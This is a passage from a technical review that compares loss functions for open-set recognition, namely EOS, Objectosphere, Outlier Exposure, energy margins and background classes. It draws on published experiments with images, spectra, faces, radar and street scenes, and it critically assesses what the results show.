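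| Unknowns | FPR | Ordinary softmax | Background class | EOS | Objectosphere | Objectosphere, scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.0001 | 0.192 | 0.201 | 0.107 | 0.186 | 0.255 |
| SVHN | 0.001 | 0.295 | 0.302 | 0.234 | 0.339 | 0.390 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 0.460 | 0.480 | 0.428 | 0.507 | 0.545 |
| SVHN | 0.1 | 0.647 | 0.698 | 0.621 | 0.689 | 0.701 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.001 | 0.071 | 0.160 | 0.178 | 0.187 | 0.258 |
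| CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.234 | 0.343 | 0.350 | 0.360 | 0.433 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 0.514 | 0.605 | 0.586 | 0.635 | 0.665 |

All the figures are far lower than for digits. At an FPR of 0.01 on CIFAR-100, even the best method rejected or mislabelled 57% of the known images. The gains are also smaller and inconsistent. On SVHN, EOS had a lower CCR than ordinary softmax at every reported FPR, so training with negatives and a uniform target made the network worse at rejecting house numbers than training without negatives. On CIFAR-100, EOS was much better than ordinary softmax but about level with the background class.

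Objectosphere improved on EOS in all seven rows. On SVHN the gain was between 0.07 and 0.11, and at three of the four FPRs Objectosphere scored above ordinary softmax while EOS scored below it. On CIFAR-100, whose unknowns most resembled the negatives, the gain was only about 0.01 at the two stricter FPRs. The scaled score, which takes the norm into account, added another 0.07 at each of those and gave the best result in every row.

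Dhamija and colleagues report the scaled score only for the network trained with Objectosphere, although they could also have multiplied the softmax score of an EOS network, or of an ordinary one, by its feature norm. Without those figures, readers cannot tell how much of the last column is due to the penalty during training and how much to the scaled score. Their table of norms covers only LeNet++, so it does not help separate the two effects. The comparison is also uneven because Objectosphere has ξ and λ to tune, while the other three methods have no comparable settings.

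### EOS and Objectosphere on spectra and faces

Two later applications ran both losses on the same data, so they offer some evidence on what the norm penalty adds.

The clearest gain comes from chemistry. Raman spectroscopy identifies a substance by shining a laser on it and measuring how the energy of the scattered light shifts. In *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach*, Balytskyi, Bendesky and colleagues (2021) recorded spectra of 40 chemicals. Twenty were amino acids, which served as the known classes. They randomly split the other 20 into ten negatives, such as progesterone and uridine, and ten unknowns, such as ampicillin and potato starch.

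A network trained without either loss accepted 10.0% of the unknown spectra as amino acids, even with a softmax threshold of 0.99, and rejected 7.0% of the amino acids. With EOS and a threshold of 0.93, it accepted no unknowns and rejected 2.37% of the amino acids. With Objectosphere and a threshold of 0.91, it accepted no unknowns and rejected only 0.26% of the amino acids. Neither the EOS nor the Objectosphere network mislabelled any amino acid at these thresholds, so the CCR at an FPR of zero was 0.976 with EOS and 0.997 with Objectosphere.

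This is a ninefold drop in wrongly rejected samples, but the conditions were favourable. All the samples were pure crystals, and the networks labelled the amino acids with 99.97% accuracy, so deciding what to reject was almost the only difficulty. Balytskyi and colleagues propose testing mixtures and noisy spectra next. They also chose the Objectosphere loss's two settings to minimise the share of rejected amino acids, the same figure they report. EOS has no equivalent settings, so some of the difference may be due to tuning.

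Face recognition gave a less favourable result. Vareto and colleagues, who include two of the three authors of the 2018 paper, worked on watchlists, where a system must recognise a limited number of enrolled people and ignore everyone else. They left large pre-trained face networks unchanged and trained a small adapter network on top of them. They tested it on three datasets with different negatives:

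- In LFW, a set of mostly good-quality portraits, 602 people were known and 1,070 others served as negatives.
- In UCCS, which consists of surveillance images from a university campus, 1,085 students were known and faces without a known identity were the negatives.
- In IJB-C, which includes many blurred video frames, the negatives were more than 13,000 LFW images.

The table shows the share of known faces that the system accepted and identified correctly at an FPR of 0.01. The third column gives the results for the pre-trained features without an adapter.

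| Dataset | Face network | No adapter | EOS | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | VGGFace2 | 0.909 | 0.821 | 0.839 |
| LFW | AFFFE | 0.697 | 0.667 | 0.679 |
| LFW | ArcFace | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.989 |
| UCCS | VGGFace2 | 0.449 | 0.572 | 0.564 |
| UCCS | AFFFE | 0.643 | 0.670 | 0.660 |
| UCCS | ArcFace | 0.701 | 0.713 | 0.724 |
| IJB-C | VGGFace2 | 0.322 | 0.377 | 0.263 |
| IJB-C | AFFFE | 0.412 | 0.337 | 0.279 |
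| IJB-C | ArcFace | 0.772 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

Objectosphere beat EOS in four of the nine rows, by at most 0.02, and lost in the other five, by as much as 0.15. It trailed by a wide margin only on IJB-C, where the negatives came from a different dataset than the known faces. On LFW, with only three training images per person, using no adapter worked best. Both losses clearly helped only on UCCS, whose images differ a good deal from those used to train the face networks. Training an adapter with negatives still usually worked better than training it on known faces alone, with EOS ahead in all nine rows and Objectosphere in eight.

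This result is inconclusive about the norm penalty for two reasons. First, the system's acceptance score does not directly use the feature norm, which the penalty is designed to change. Second, the researchers set the margin to ξ = 1, but the norms on IJB-C were well above 1 for both known and unknown faces. With such a low margin, the penalty probably had no effect on most known faces and only pushed down the norms of the negatives. On UCCS, where the researchers found these settings worked best, Objectosphere did reduce the overlap between the norms of known and unknown faces.

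Vareto and colleagues also proposed a loss that combines EOS with a stricter target for known faces. They left out the Objectosphere penalty because including it would have given the loss three settings to tune.

### In an object detector, on radar images and in street scenes

The 2018 paper took much of its motivation from object detectors. These first propose regions of an image that might contain something and then classify each region, so they constantly have to reject regions with nothing of interest in them. A conference reviewer of the paper by Dhamija and colleagues therefore asked for a test inside a real detector and suggested Faster R-CNN, a widely used one. The published version has no such test, though it does include the comparison with established evaluation measures that another reviewer wanted. (A third reviewer disliked the title. "Agnostophobia" means fear of the unknown,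 and a network trained this way might, the reviewer thought, be the more fearful one.)

*Fast and Automatic Object Registration for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Manufacturing* (Geiß, Baresch and colleagues, 2022) added Objectosphere to Faster R-CNN for a robot that sorts plastic fruit. The known classes were apple, tomato and lime. The negatives included background regions of the images and 20 other objects, with two images of each object. The unknowns were a ficus, which appeared 18 times in the test images, and a kiwi, which appeared 13 times.

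With its usual loss, the detector labelled most of the unknown objects as known fruit, mainly apples, with scores above 80%. Objectosphere reduced these false detections, especially for the kiwi. When the researchers added a term that draws each known class towards its average feature vector, the detector falsely detected the kiwi only once, and the ficus less often and rarely with a score above 90%. Geiß and colleagues conclude that the problem is smaller but not solved. Their test is only an encouraging demonstration, because it covers 31 appearances of two objects and the results are mostly given as plots rather than counts. They did not test EOS on its own.

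Their settings, ξ = 300 and λ = 0.0001, also show how little guidance there was for choosing these values. They make the penalty for a known sample at the origin, λξ², equal to 9, which is 900 times the 0.01 that results from the values Vareto and colleagues used for faces.

In radar work, unwanted objects are called confusers. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, trained ResNet-18 networks with Objectosphere to recognise ten kinds of target. Three other kinds of object served as negatives, and the remaining kinds in the dataset appeared only in the test. Real radar images are expensive, so most training images were simulated. The researchers set ξ to 50 and used the feature norm as the acceptance score, without multiplying it by the softmax score.

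A single network reached an AUROC of 0.823 when trained only on simulated images and 0.912 when 250 real images were added. Averaging the norms and outputs of 25 networks raised the AUROC with real images to 0.952 but lowered the AUROC without them to 0.797. The norm thus separates targets from confusers fairly well, provided that the training set includes some real data. Objectosphere's contribution is unknown, because Flynn and colleagues trained every network with it and did not compare it with another loss. The last layer of their networks also has bias terms, so the loss on a negative is not guaranteed to be lowest at the origin.

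A third system, described in *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (Sodano, Magistri and colleagues, 2024), keeps the norm penalty but drops the uniform target. It labels every pixel of a street scene with a class such as road or car, and is also meant to find pixels that belong to something new. Its negatives are the areas that annotators had left unlabelled in the ordinary training images, so no extra data had to be collected. One branch of the network assigns the known classes. The other pushes the feature vectors of known pixels outwards and those of unlabelled pixels towards zero, and uses a second loss to make the known classes point in different directions. A pixel counts as unknown if it fits none of the known classes in the first branch and has a small norm in the second, with both criteria weighted equally.

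In January 2024 this system ranked first on three of the five measures of SegmentMeIfYouCan, a public benchmark for unexpected objects on roads. On another dataset, Sodano and colleagues tested the two branches separately and together. With the threshold set to catch 95% of unknown pixels, the system wrongly flagged 55.8% of known pixels using the first branch alone, 69.7% using the second alone and 6.9% using both.

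This large effect suggests that the norm carries information that the distance to known classes does not. But removing the branch removes both the norm penalty and the loss on directions, so the figures do not show the effect of the penalty alone. The system does not use EOS, so the result does not measure its effect either.

### Telling new classes apart

Most of these systems treat the unknowns as one group to be rejected, but some applications also need to find new classes among the rejected inputs and learn them. *Moving Towards Open Set Incremental Learning* describes such a system for recognising who wrote a text. The system clusters the rejected texts, treats the largest clusters as new authors and retrains the classifier to include them. The paper argues that Objectosphere makes unknown classes hard to separate afterwards because it presses them towards one point, which would make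 the clustering step harder.

The objection is plausible, though the paper states it in a single sentence and includes no experiment with Objectosphere. The norm penalty shortens a negative's feature vector without changing its direction, so if two new classes kept different directions, one could rescale their vectors to equal length and still tell them apart. But neither part of the loss rewards the network for keeping those directions different. EOS also trains the network to remove resemblances that make a negative look more like one known class than another, and these might have helped sort the rejected inputs. The paper's results suggest that the task is hard even without Objectosphere. Its best clustering scored 0.33 on a scale where 1 means that the clusters match the true authors perfectly.

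The street-scene system by Sodano and colleagues gets around the problem by using the branch with the norm penalty only to help decide whether a pixel is unknown. To decide which new class the pixel belongs to, the system uses the outputs of the other branch, where training doesn't push the outputs of unknown pixels towards zero. If an unknown pixel's output is close to the average of a new class that the system has already found, the pixel joins that class. Otherwise, it starts another.

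They tested this with trains, motorcycles and bicycles as the new classes. They measured the overlap between each discovered region and the true one as a percentage of the area the two cover together.

| Method | Train | Motorcycle | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background class, then clustering | 0 | 32.3 | 32.8 |
| Two branches | 62.4 | 62.2 | 56.8 |
| Ordinary training with all three classes known | 72.3 | 69.3 | 60.9 |

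The two-branch system scored within about ten points of a network that had trained on these classes. A designer can therefore use the norm penalty for rejection and still discover new classes by adding a second branch. Sodano and colleagues did not test the objection directly, which would require trying to separate the new classes by the features of the penalised branch.

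## The view that a uniform softmax target is enough

The argument for using EOS alone is that the uniform target already separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and that tuning the norm penalty takes extra training runs for little benefit. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the uniform target as the basic setting for training with negatives and note that most later methods use the same loss or another that acts only on the network's outputs.

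### One target under three names

Lee and colleagues presented the uniform target as the confidence loss in 2018, some months before Dhamija and colleagues presented EOS. Lee and colleagues used a second network to generate images as negatives. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich then used the same loss in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2019), but took their negatives from a large, varied collection of real photographs meant to represent natural images in general.

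The Outlier Exposure (OE) loss is

J_OE = mean of −log p_c over known samples + λ_OE · mean of −(1/C) · (log p_1 + … + log p_C) over negatives

Van den Bergh and colleagues consider OE essentially equivalent to EOS. The only difference they see is the weight of the negatives, which OE sets to 0.5 for images and EOS to 1.

### What a perfectly trained network would output

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out where the confidence loss leads if the network can represent any function and has unlimited data. Let π(x) be the probability that x is a known sample and not a negative, and let q_c(x) be the probability of class c if x is known. The network with the lowest loss then outputs

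p_c(x) = π(x) · q_c(x) + (1 − π(x)) / C

The best theoretical argument for the view that the uniform target is enough is that an ideal network's softmax score already reflects how likely the input is to be known, without using the feature norm. Suppose a digit network receives a vertical stroke that has a 30% chance of being a digit and, if it is a digit, must be a 1. The ideal probability for class 1 is 0.3 + 0.7/10 = 0.37, compared with 1 for a stroke that is certainly a 1.

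In the formula, halving the weight of the negatives has the same effect as halving their number. The stroke's chance of being a digit then counts as 0.46 instead of 0.30, and its ideal score rises from 0.37 to 0.52. If each input clearly resembles only one digit, whether or not it is one, the order of the scores stays the same and a different threshold compensates for the change. The order can change if some inputs resemble several digits. A character that is certainly a digit, but equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, has an ideal score of 0.50 at either weight, so it ranks above the stroke at full weight and below it at half weight.

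The norm could help with ambiguous digits, because the softmax score cannot distinguish doubt about which digit a character is from doubt about whether it is a digit. A digit equally likely to be a 4 or a 9 scores 0.50, and so does a character that has a 44% chance of being a digit and would certainly be a 1 if it were. Objectosphere training pushes the length of the ambiguous digit's feature vector above ξ, whichever class it belongs to, and a wide network can produce a long feature vector that favours the 4 and the 9 equally. A score that included the norm could then rank this digit above the character that may not be a digit. The benefit is limited because the network will mislabel about half of such digits, and those do not raise CCR.

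Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that their results hold only in the limit. A real network may approach the ideal extremely slowly, and each loss may lead it to different solutions on the way. The ideal also concerns only known samples and negatives, so the theorem does not show whether the norm penalty helps or harms with unknowns, which appear in neither group.

### Shorter features without a norm penalty

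Dhamija and colleagues added the penalty because EOS allows long feature vectors if they favour no class. But the uniform target seems to shorten features anyway. Van den Bergh and colleagues noticed this when they tried an acceptance score that divides by the feature norm. Networks trained with OE or Objectosphere consistently produced norms below 1, unlike networks trained by the other methods they tested. Dividing by a norm below 1 has the opposite of the intended effect, so they added 1 to the norm.

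A likely reason is neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. Late in training, a network gives all samples of a known class nearly the same feature vector, which points along that class's weight vector. Features of known samples then occupy at most C of the M available dimensions. Negatives pass through the same backbone, and if their features also lie mostly in those C dimensions, those features will be small once the logits are equal.

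Wu and colleagues offer mixed evidence on whether the features of unknowns stay in the subspace that the known classes occupy. They plotted the features of house numbers in a network trained on CIFAR-10. OE had drawn the house numbers together and away from the known classes, although nothing in the loss refers to features, but they still lay almost entirely in that subspace. Wu and colleagues also measured how far feature vectors extend outside the space spanned by the weight vectors. Unknowns exceeded known samples on this measure by 0.13 after ordinary training and by 0.42 after OE, so the uniform target does seem to move some of the response into other dimensions. Neither the plot nor this measure gives the length of the vectors, so the low norms that van den Bergh and colleagues found are better evidence of shrinking.

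### Margins on the energy

A network can also separate negatives by explicit geometry without using the feature norm. Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed a loss on the log-sum-exp of the logits,

L(x) = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

whose negative they call the energy. Their method takes a trained classifier and fine-tunes it with cross-entropy on the known samples plus a penalty with two margins, a and b, where a is larger than b:

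(max(a − L(x), 0))², if x belongs to a known class

(max(L(x) − b, 0))², if x is a negative

The form resembles the Objectosphere penalty, with a floor for known samples and a ceiling for negatives. It acts on the overall level of the logits, which does not affect the softmax output. Logits of 6, 2 and 0 give the same softmax output as logits of 1, −3 and −5, but L is 6.02 for the first set and 1.02 for the second. Three logits of 6 would give exactly the uniform softmax that EOS targets for negatives, but L would be 7.10, which could be far above the ceiling.

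The energy loss also constrains known samples in a way that Objectosphere does not. A known sample meets the Objectosphere margin if its feature vector is long in any direction, including directions that no class uses. A high L requires length in directions that produce large logits. But if the last layer has no bias terms, a negative can still have a long feature vector at right angles to all the weight vectors under the energy loss, because this does not affect the logits.

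It also doesn't require equal probabilities for negatives. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that in the ideal case L rises from b to a in proportion to π(x), while the class probabilities remain those of an ordinary classifier. So the softmax could label a handwritten q a 9 with near certainty even though its L is low. The user therefore has to accept or reject inputs by L, not by the softmax score.

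Bitterwolf and colleagues compared this method with OE, using photographs from OpenImages as negatives. They set the threshold so that the network accepted 95% of known samples, then measured the percentage of unknowns it accepted. Their averages cover seven test sets for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100, including house numbers, indoor scenes and noise.

| Known classes | Measure | No negatives | OE | Energy |
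|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unknowns accepted, average | 53.0 | 15.2 | 18.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Unknowns accepted, CIFAR-100 only | 60.4 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Closed-set accuracy | 95.2 | 95.1 | 94.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Unknowns accepted, average | 67.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Unknowns accepted, CIFAR-10 only | 80.6 | 84.6 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Closed-set accuracy | 77.2 | 77.2 | 73.5 |

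The energy margins did slightly worse here than the uniform target on average, and clearly worse on the other CIFAR dataset, whose classes are closest to the known ones. They also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 3.7 points. Training may explain part of the gap, because the energy network had only ten epochs of fine-tuning, while the OE network trained with negatives from the start. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned both in the same way with other negatives, and found energy slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 (3.0% of unknowns accepted against 3.4%) but behind on CIFAR-100 (42.3% against 37.8%). Neither comparison gives much reason to replace the uniform target with energy margins.

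### Negatives at right angles to the known classes

Wu and colleagues use neural collapse differently. If the known classes occupy only C of the M dimensions, the rest are free for negatives. Their separation loss for a negative is the average size of the cosine between its feature vector and the weight vectors:

L_Sep(x) = (|cos α_1| + … + |cos α_C|) / C

The separation loss is zero when the feature vector is at right angles to every weight vector. It constrains the direction of a negative's feature vector but not its length, while the Objectosphere penalty constrains only the length, so one can be near zero when the other is not. In the example with a third feature that no class uses, a negative at (0, 0, 50) has a separation loss of zero but a large norm penalty. A negative at (0.1, 0, 0) has almost no norm penalty but a separation loss of 0.67, the same as at (3, 0, 0).

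Wu and colleagues added this loss to OE, along with a clustering loss that aligns each known sample with the weight vector of its class. They used 300,000 small web images as negatives and tested on house numbers, textures and three sets of scenes. The table gives the average percentage of unknowns accepted when the network accepts 95% of known samples.

| Losses in addition to cross-entropy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
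|---|---|---|
| OE | 3.36 | 37.77 |
| OE and clustering | 3.62 | 39.91 |
| OE and separation | 2.65 | 33.30 |
| OE, clustering and separation | 2.49 | 29.47 |

The drop in the share of accepted unknowns from 37.8% to 29.5% on CIFAR-100 counts against the view that the uniform target is enough. The gain was smaller on ImageNet, where the full method reduced the share from 59.7% to 56.7% with a ResNet-50 and from 57.5% to 56.9% with a vision transformer. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the unknowns, a test closer to open-set recognition, the share fell only from 25.1% to 24.6%. The method also needs more features than classes to work as intended. With 64 features for 100 classes, the share fell only from 46.4% to 44.3%.

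Wu and colleagues' method is easier to tune than Objectosphere. When they varied the weights of both added losses from 0.1 to 2 on CIFAR-10, the share of accepted unknowns stayed between 2.2% and 2.7%. The choice between cosines and Euclidean distances matters much more. When they replaced the cosines with Euclidean distances between feature vectors and weight vectors, the result on CIFAR-100 was 43.2%, worse than with OE alone.

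None of this directly supports the norm penalty. Wu and colleagues present their work as the first to use negatives to separate features, but Objectosphere had done so six years earlier, and their experiments do not include Objectosphere. Their results suggest that a well-chosen constraint on features can improve on the uniform target, but their constraint does not involve feature length.

### Objectosphere against Outlier Exposure

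Van den Bergh and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained some networks with OE and others with Objectosphere, using the same known classes and negatives, and used the ordinary softmax score to decide which inputs to accept. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | AUOSCR, no negatives | AUOSCR, OE | AUOSCR, Objectosphere | CCR at 1% FPR, OE | CCR at 1% FPR, Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
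| P1 | 75.6 | 77.4 | 77.7 | 62.7 | 64.9 |
| P2 | 64.9 | 66.9 | 67.8 | 20.9 | 25.1 |
| P3 | 78.1 | 77.7 | 78.1 | 21.8 | 26.6 |
| CIFAR+50 | 90.4 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 83.5 | 85.1 |

Measured by AUOSCR, the uniform target accounts for most of the gain from training with negatives. It accounts for all 5.8 points of the gain on CIFAR+50, 1.8 of 2.1 points on P1, and 2.0 of 2.9 points on P2. On P3, neither method improved on training without negatives. Van den Bergh and colleagues attribute this to magnitude collapse, in which the features of known classes shrink when negatives resemble those classes.

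Objectosphere leads by 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4 points on the three ImageNet protocols. Its closed-set accuracy is also higher, by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3 points, so much of the lead may come from labelling known images correctly rather than from rejecting unknowns. On P2, 0.6 points of accuracy is nine images out of 1,500. Van den Bergh and colleagues give no spread for the ImageNet results, so these apparently come from one training run per method. A second run with a different random start could easily change the outcome for nine images. If the two methods were equally good, Objectosphere would still lead on all three protocols one time in eight.

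The differences are larger at strict thresholds, but also noisier. At an FPR of 1%, Objectosphere led by 2 to 5 points on all four benchmarks. That FPR corresponds to 27 unknown images on P2 and 82 on P3, and the CCR of OE on P3 rises from 21.8 to 66.9 as the FPR goes from 1% to 10%, so slightly different scores on a few unknown images can shift the CCR by a point or more.

Objectosphere's lead over OE on CIFAR+50 and CIFAR+10 could be due to chance. Over the five trials of CIFAR+50, at an FPR of 0.1%, the mean CCR was 66.7 with OE (standard deviation 7.6) and 70.2 with Objectosphere (standard deviation 8.2). If the trials of the two methods were independent, the standard error of this 3.5-point difference would be √((7.6² + 8.2²)/5) = 5.0 points. On CIFAR+10, Objectosphere led by 8.1 points at the same FPR, with a standard error of about 10. These calculations may overstate the uncertainty,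 because each trial uses different classes and some choices of classes are harder than others for any method. Comparing the two methods within each trial would remove that variation, but this can't be done from the published means and standard deviations.

Even if Objectosphere's lead over OE is real, it may not come from the norm penalty, because Objectosphere is built on EOS, which weights negatives differently from OE. OE multiplies an average over negatives by 0.5, while EOS counts each negative image as much as each known image. If the training code follows these formulas and the ImageNet classes are of similar size, the total weight of the negatives in EOS, relative to the known samples, is 0.58 on P1, 1.03 on P2 and 0.64 on P3. This is close to OE's weighting on P1 and P3 but about twice as heavy on P2, where Objectosphere had its largest lead in AUOSCR. On CIFAR+50 the relative weight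 is 1.25, but the two methods had the same AUOSCR. Bitterwolf and colleagues used a weight of 1 for their OE networks and found it a sound choice, but that does not show how 0.5 would have done on these benchmarks.

Tuning also favoured Objectosphere. Van den Bergh and colleagues chose ξ and λ from nine combinations but took the OE weight from the original paper. Choosing among nine networks can raise the result a little even if the settings make no difference, and it takes nine training runs instead of one.

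The softmax score could hide some of the norm penalty's benefit, because it discards some information about the feature norm. Van den Bergh and colleagues also scored the same networks by their largest logit, which depends more directly on the norm. By this measure, Objectosphere's lead in AUOSCR was 0.2 points on P1, 1.1 on P2 and 0.6 on P3, hardly more than with softmax. They did not report the scaled score.

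A clean test would be to train EOS with and without the norm penalty, keeping the weight on negatives the same and repeating each run from several random starts. Objectosphere led on photographs in the 2018 experiments, which also kept that weight the same but reported only one figure per method.

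## The view that unfamiliar inputs need an output of their own

With the uniform target, a network can mark an input as unfamiliar only by spreading probability evenly over the C known classes. A background class adds an output, number C+1, for unfamiliar inputs, so a digit network can put 0.9 on "none of these" instead of 0.1 on every digit. This approach is older than EOS and much more common, and Bisgin and colleagues call it the prevailing one in the literature.

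### From a constant to a trained output

Matan and colleagues came close to a background class in 1990. They wanted to stop softmax from giving a class a high probability when its logit was small, and they did it, as Dhamija and colleagues describe, by adding a constant to the denominator:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(α) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

The constant works like an extra output whose logit is always α, which Matan and colleagues thought of as "none of the above". With α = 3, logits of 6, 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.93, while logits of 1, −3 and −5 give it only 0.12. Ordinary softmax gives it 0.98 in both cases. The constant needs no negatives, because training never changes it. During training, it only forces the network to produce logits well above α for known samples.

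A modern background class replaces the constant with a logit that depends on the image, z_(C+1) = w_(C+1) · F(x), and the network learns the weight vector w_(C+1) from negatives. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy with C+1 outputs. For a negative it equals −log p_(C+1), and its gradient is

∂J/∂z_c = p_c for each known class c

∂J/∂z_(C+1) = p_(C+1) − 1

Training therefore lowers every known logit in proportion to its probability and raises the background logit, whereas EOS evens out the known logits. In a network without bias terms, a negative with a zero feature vector gives all C+1 outputs equal probability, so its loss is log(C+1), or 2.40 for ten digits. The loss approaches zero only if the feature vector grows in a direction that favours the background output. A background class thus encourages long feature vectors for negatives, whereas Objectosphere penalises them.

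The method is routine in object detection, where a background class can absorb the many proposed regions that contain nothing of interest. Negatives are easy to get because every training photograph contains many of them. Dhamija and colleagues point out that the usual detection benchmarks also overstate how well the method works, because the test images have the same kind of background as the training images. In the real world, a detector encounters objects that nobody collected for training, and the method relies on the untested assumption that these, too, will score higher as background than as any known class. As far as Dhamija and colleagues knew, no one had formally tested this on unknown classes before 2018.

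### Leaving the extra output out of the score

Palechor and colleagues and Bisgin and colleagues use the largest probability among the known classes as the acceptance score for such a network, and ignore the background output even when it is the largest of all. They do not use the more obvious score, 1 − p_(C+1), which is the probability that the input is not background. They argue that a low background probability does not imply a high probability for any one known class, and that a high background probability already lowers the known-class probabilities, because all the probabilities add up to 1. They conclude that the background probability adds no useful information. Ignoring it also lets them score networks with and without a background class in the same way.

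That conclusion goes too far. Suppose a digit network's probabilities are accurate, and consider two inputs:

- One has 0.45 on the 4, 0.05 spread over the other digits and 0.50 on the background.
- The other has 0.45 on the 4, 0.45 on the 9 and 0.10 on the background.

The largest known probability is 0.45 for both inputs. But accepting 100 inputs like the one with a background probability of 0.50 yields 45 correctly labelled digits and 50 false positives, while accepting 100 like the ambiguous digit yields 45 correctly labelled digits and 10 false positives. Dividing the largest known probability by the background probability would separate them, giving 0.9 for the possible non-digit and 4.5 for the ambiguous digit. If the unknowns were distributed like the negatives, ranking inputs by this ratio would give the best possible OSCR curve, because the ratio is the number of correct acceptances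 per false positive.

A better reason to leave out the extra output is that the unknowns may not be distributed like the negatives. The background probability reflects what the network learned about one particular collection of negatives. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that the top known probability depends less on the choice of collection, because it is high only when the background probability is low and the network clearly favours one known class.

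### One region for everything unfamiliar

Dhamija and colleagues object that a background class forces all unknowns into one region. They support this with a plot of the two features of LeNet++, trained on digits with a background class for Latin letters. Most Devanagari characters fall in the background region. Many others overlap the digits, either near the origin or far out in the regions of digits next to the background region.

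The points near the origin do little harm. With eleven outputs and no bias terms, each class has a probability of 0.09 there, so any sensible threshold rejects the input. The characters far from the origin do most of the harm because they get a high probability for some digit, which helps to explain why the background class did so much worse than EOS on this test.

Objectosphere also aims to send unfamiliar inputs to a single point, the origin, so the objection to a background class must be about where its region lies. The origin touches the region of every digit, while the background region in this plot does not. With two-dimensional features and no bias terms, each class occupies a wedge with only two neighbours. If a Devanagari character shares most of its features with a digit on the far side of the plane, its feature vector has to move a long way to reach the background wedge.

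This restriction goes away with more features. Eleven classes need only ten features for every region to border every other, and the ResNet-18 in the same paper had 1,024. In that network, the background class did better than EOS on house numbers at all four FPRs, by 0.05 to 0.09, and the two were about level on CIFAR-100. Dhamija and colleagues acknowledge that the background class also beat both EOS and unscaled Objectosphere there at very low FPRs. The picture is therefore good evidence about LeNet++ but little evidence about the networks people use in practice.

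If one region is still too restrictive, a network can also have several background outputs and use the largest, or have one output for each negative class if the negatives have labels. In 2021, Roy and colleagues gave each negative skin disease its own output and added up the probabilities of all the negative diseases at test time. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, this greatly improved on methods that treated the negatives as one class.

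### The ideal outputs

Bitterwolf and colleagues also defended the background class on theoretical grounds, by comparing its ideal output with that of the uniform target. As before, π is the probability that the input x is known, and q_c is the probability that x belongs to class c if it is known.

Under the uniform target, x comes with the label c with probability π · q_c and with the uniform target with probability 1 − π. Its expected loss is

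−π · (q_1 log p_1 + … + q_C log p_C) − (1 − π) · (log p_1 + … + log p_C)/C

Collecting the terms for each class turns this into −Σ t_c log p_c, with

t_c = π · q_c + (1 − π)/C

The t_c sum to 1, so the expected loss is a cross-entropy with target t. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the target, so the ideal output is p_c = t_c.

With a background class, the expected loss is

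−π · (q_1 log p_1 + … + q_C log p_C) − (1 − π) · log p_(C+1)

This is already a cross-entropy, with targets π · q_c for the known classes and 1 − π for the extra output. These also add up to 1, so the ideal network outputs

p_c = π · q_c for the known classes, and p_(C+1) = 1 − π

Suppose there are ten known classes and an input has a 0.5 probability of belonging to one of them. If it does, it belongs to class A with probability 0.9. The uniform target gives class A a probability of 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5/10 = 0.50. Using a background class instead gives class A 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.45 and the background class 0.50. Spreading that 0.50 evenly over the ten known classes adds 0.05 to each, which exactly reproduces the output of the uniform target.

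Both methods therefore learn from the same two quantities: how likely the input is to be known and, if it is known, which class it belongs to. If one method does better than the other, the cause must be finite data, the way training proceeds, the weight on the negatives, or the score. Where the negatives end up in feature space matters only if it affects one of these.

The two are not quite interchangeable, though. One can compute the uniform target's output from that of a background class, but not the reverse, because the uniform target blends the two quantities. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this loss of information with an imaginary classifier that sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country, with poker chips as negatives. One side of the coin is the same in every country. An ideal network trained with the uniform target gives every country the same probability whether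 it sees that side or a poker chip. A network with a background class gives the extra output nearly all the probability for the chip and almost none for that side of the coin.

The loss is fairly small for an open-set classifier, because a coin that shows only its common side would nearly always be assigned the wrong country anyway and so contribute little to CCR. But the blending can also put inputs that do count in the wrong order. In the digit example, the uniform target would score the possible non-digit at 0.45 + 0.50/10 = 0.50 and the ambiguous digit at 0.45 + 0.10/10 = 0.46, which ranks the input with five times as many false positives higher. The effect shrinks as the number of classes grows. With 151 known classes, as in P3, the scores would be 0.453 and 0.451.

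### The two targets under equal conditions

Real networks can only approximate the ideal one, so Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained some. Their experiments comparing OE with energy margins included a network with a background class, which used the same architecture and training schedule as OE. The table again shows the percentage of unknowns accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of known samples.

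| Known classes | Unknowns | OE | Background class, score 1 − p_(C+1) | Background class, top known probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Average of seven sets | 15.2 | 18.8 | 16.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 9.6 | 2.4 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 54.1 | 72.0 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Average of six sets | 35.0 | 31.1 | 33.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 47.4 | 11.6 | 37.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 84.6 | 93.9 | 84.5 |

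When OE and the background class both used the highest known-class probability, their averages were less than two points apart, with OE ahead on CIFAR-10 and the background class ahead on CIFAR-100. Across five combinations of known classes and negatives, OE accepted an average of 19.5% of the unknowns and the background class 19.6%, compared with 60.8% for a network trained without negatives. Closed-set accuracy was also nearly the same, at 95.1% and 95.2% on CIFAR-10 and 77.2% and 77.6% on CIFAR-100.

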